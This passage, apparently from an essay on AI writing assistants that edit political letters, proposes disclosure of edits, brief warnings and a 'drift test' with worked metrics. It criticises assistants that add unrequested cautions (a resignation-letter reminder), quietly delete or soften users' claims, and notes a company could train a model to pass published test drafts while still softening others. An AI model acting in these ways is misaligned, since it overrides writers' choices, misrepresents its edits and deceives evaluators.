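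Ordinary tracked changes may not be enough, because a reader faced with forty small alterations will probably accept them all, including the two that affect the argument. The assistant would need to separate those two from the rest, and it may overlook some of its own changes. A second model could list the claims in both versions and compare them, but this would make editing slower and more expensive. None of this helps with autocomplete, because there is no earlier draft to compare.

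The same openness should apply to factual and legal risks. If the assistant quietly deletes the sentence about bribes, the landlord may put it back, or repeat it at a public meeting, without knowing that the councillor could sue him. The assistant would do better to keep the sentence and tell him he needs evidence for it. If a sentence contains a threat or a home address, the assistant should decline to help with it, explain why, and edit the rest.

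Too many warnings would annoy people and could teach them to censor themselves. An example in OpenAI's October 2025 Spec shows how easily a model could overdo it. A user wants a resignation letter, and in the preferred response the model pauses before writing it to remind him that he is saving for a house. The reminder may be kind, but a landlord who got a similar one about his relationship with his tenants each time he wrote to the council would soon find it patronizing. Notes should be brief and cover only facts the writer may have wrong and legal trouble he may not expect, and the model should then leave the decision to him.

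### Treat opposing sides alike and publish the results

If the assistant adds a hedge to the landlord's letter, it should add one to an equally forceful letter from a tenant. But it could treat both sides equally by weakening both letters, so equal treatment can't replace the rule about keeping claims. And if only the landlord's letter misquotes the law, a fair assistant will raise a concern about that letter alone.

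Developers should test for equal treatment across many drafts, because nobody can check for it by looking at one letter, and they should publish the results. They should test finished products as well as models, because a company's hidden instructions can create a slant that the underlying model lacks. Publishing is politically risky, since somebody will write a story about any difference the tests find. But outside researchers can run such tests anyway, and a company that has published its own figures can at least show whether they are improving.

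Governments should probably not be the ones to score political neutrality. Brown describes a warning by the philosophers Bartlomiej Chomanski and Lode Lauwaert that mandatory labels for AI-generated political content would give officials a reason to look hardest at messages they dislike. An official test of political neutrality would give them the same reason.

### A drift test

A developer could begin with drafts from people on both sides of an issue, matched for length, type and how strongly the writers say they feel. People who don't know which drafts are edited would score each one from 0 (against the rent freeze) to 1 (in favor), before and after editing. Three numbers would then summarize the assistant's behavior:

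- **Drift** is the average score after editing minus the average score before.
- **Spread ratio** is the standard deviation of the scores after editing divided by the standard deviation before.
- **Omission rate** is the share of contested claims in the original drafts that are missing from the edited ones.

Suppose two drafts from landlords score 0.10 and 0.30, two from tenants score 0.70 and 0.90, and each draft contains five contested claims. The average score is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.316.

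| What the assistant does | Scores after editing | Drift | Spread ratio | Omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserves every claim | 0.10, 0.30, 0.70, 0.90 | 0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Softens both sides | 0.18, 0.34, 0.66, 0.82 | 0 | 0.80 | 0% |
| Strengthens both sides | 0.06, 0.28, 0.72, 0.94 | 0 | 1.10 | 0% |
| Moves everyone toward the tenants | 0.15, 0.35, 0.75, 0.95 | +0.05 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Softens only the landlords | 0.20, 0.40, 0.70, 0.90 | +0.05 | 0.85 | 0% |
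| Deletes accusations, keeps demands | 0.10, 0.30, 0.70, 0.90 | 0 | 1.00 | 25% |

No single measure detects every problem. Drift does not detect when an assistant softens both sides, the spread ratio does not detect when it moves everyone in the same direction, and only the omission rate detects when it drops a quarter of the claims.

The developer should also report results for each side separately. If an assistant gave both landlords a score of 0.20 and both tenants 0.80, the overall spread ratio would look harmless at 0.95, even though all the variety within each side had disappeared. A councillor could no longer tell a furious landlord from a mildly annoyed one. The developer should report each issue separately too, because a lean toward feminism and a lean against atheism could cancel out in a combined average.

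A developer can detect a small drift with a moderate number of drafts. If individual edits change scores by 0.02 on average, give or take a random 0.10, a test needs about 196 drafts, or 98 from each side, for an 80% chance of detecting the drift. With ten readers for each version, as in the main British study, that comes to 3,920 ratings per issue. If each reader rated ten texts, 392 people could do it. A drift of 0.01 would need four times as many drafts. A model could score the texts more cheaply, but the developer would first have to check it against human readers, especially on neutral texts.

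The test should select drafts by what the writers say they believe. Selecting drafts that scored as extreme would make the spread of scores shrink even without any editing, through regression to the mean. Selecting by stated belief reduces this problem, and new readers should score some unedited drafts a second time to measure how much remains. A human copy editor should also edit a sample for comparison, because even careful people sometimes drop a claim.

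The developer should run the test with several common requests, such as "fix my grammar", "improve this" and "make this more professional". A grammar check should produce almost no drift, a spread ratio close to 1 and almost no omissions. There is no obvious passing score for "professional", since some people who ask for that want a milder letter. Asking the writers afterwards whether the edited version still makes their argument would help set one.

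An outside group should keep some of the drafts secret and replace them regularly. Otherwise a company could train its model to handle the published drafts perfectly while the model still softened what other people write.
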